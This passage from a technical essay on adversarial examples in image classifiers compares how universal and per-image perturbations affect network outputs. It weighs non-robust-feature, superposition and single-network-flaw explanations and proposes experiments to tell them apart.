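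They first tried the method on pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs. For 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum of the two photographs the same label as one of them. In 96% of these cases, it was the label of the photograph with the higher correlation.

A universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" dominated the network's output. The scores for the perturbed photograph correlated more strongly with those for the perturbation alone than with those for the photograph alone. The correlation with the photograph was close to zero, so the photograph acted like background noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated, though less strongly. Zhang and colleagues then optimised new targeted perturbations using unrelated images as backgrounds, and these perturbations worked about as well as ones made with the original training images.

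By contrast, when a PGD perturbation was made for a single image, the scores for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with the scores for the sum of the two. The original photograph's scores correlated more strongly, even though the network labelled the sum incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its image. This is consistent with the relabelling experiment, because the networks of Ilyas and colleagues were never given a perturbation without an image.

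An adversarial image can correlate highly with the original photograph even when the attack has substantially changed the features that decide the label. If 1,000 scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, raising just one of them by 10 still leaves a correlation of about 0.95 with the original scores. The network can then assign a wrong label with very high confidence, even though the image is almost unchanged by this measure.

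The difference between the two kinds of perturbation matters for any theory based on a linear network. In the model of Stevinson and colleagues, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $W_dW_e\delta$ whatever the image, so every perturbation is universal in this sense. PGD perturbations on VGG19 depend on the image, so the formula can apply to such networks only locally, with a different encoder matrix around each image.

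### What each explanation predicts about hidden features

For targeted attacks on individual images, the three explanations imply the following:

| Explanation | Hidden features of perturbed images | Effect on other networks | Training on relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Move towards natural images of the target class | Usually a similar shift | Teaches the original task |
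| Superposition | Move towards the target class, with unusual combinations of features | Similar only if the networks arrange features alike | Should teach part of the task |
| Flaws of one network | May stop just past the boundary or scatter | Little change | Teaches little |

A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every image. If that pattern dominates the images, their features should all lie close together, whatever their true class. The similarity matrix would then be almost uniformly bright, and sorting it by true class would show no blocks. Zhang and colleagues measured only the outputs, so this remains a prediction.

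The regrouping of perturbed images around the wrong class is evidence against the view that most attacks on standardly trained networks exploit isolated flaws, but it doesn't show whether they exploit non-robust features or superposition. In a collapsed network, the direction $w_t-w_s$ points from one class mean to the other, so both explanations predict the same shift. Divergence between the clean and perturbed matrices in later layers doesn't identify the cause either, because those layers can amplify a small difference from any of the three causes. Training a network to keep the two matrices similar could also suppress any of the three causes.

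The relabelling experiment doesn't separate the two either. In Model B, the best perturbation added 0.025 of real evidence for the target class along with 0.035 for the unrelated third class. A network trained on many such inputs would learn something true about the target class. Gorton and Lewis likewise argue that superposition can explain Ilyas and colleagues' result.

The two theories disagree about what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the permitted perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile in one where it overlaps with them. Researchers could test this by training two networks on the same images while forcing their features into different arrangements. If fragility comes from the data, attacks on the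 same image should exploit the same patterns in both networks and transfer between them. If it comes from the overlaps, the perturbations should change with the arrangement. In the bottleneck experiment, a partial version of this test, overlap changed the form of the attacks much more than their success. A full version would also have to control the overlaps in earlier layers, and no method for doing that exists yet.

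A simpler experiment would connect these explanations to the similarity matrices by building one matrix for adversarial examples that transfer and another for those that don't, each sorted by assigned label. Crawford and colleagues can separate the two kinds, but they did not examine where each lies among the hidden features. If the blocks were bright for the examples that transfer and faint for the rest, that would mean a diffuse matrix combines examples that succeed for two different reasons, in proportions that depend on the perturbation budget.
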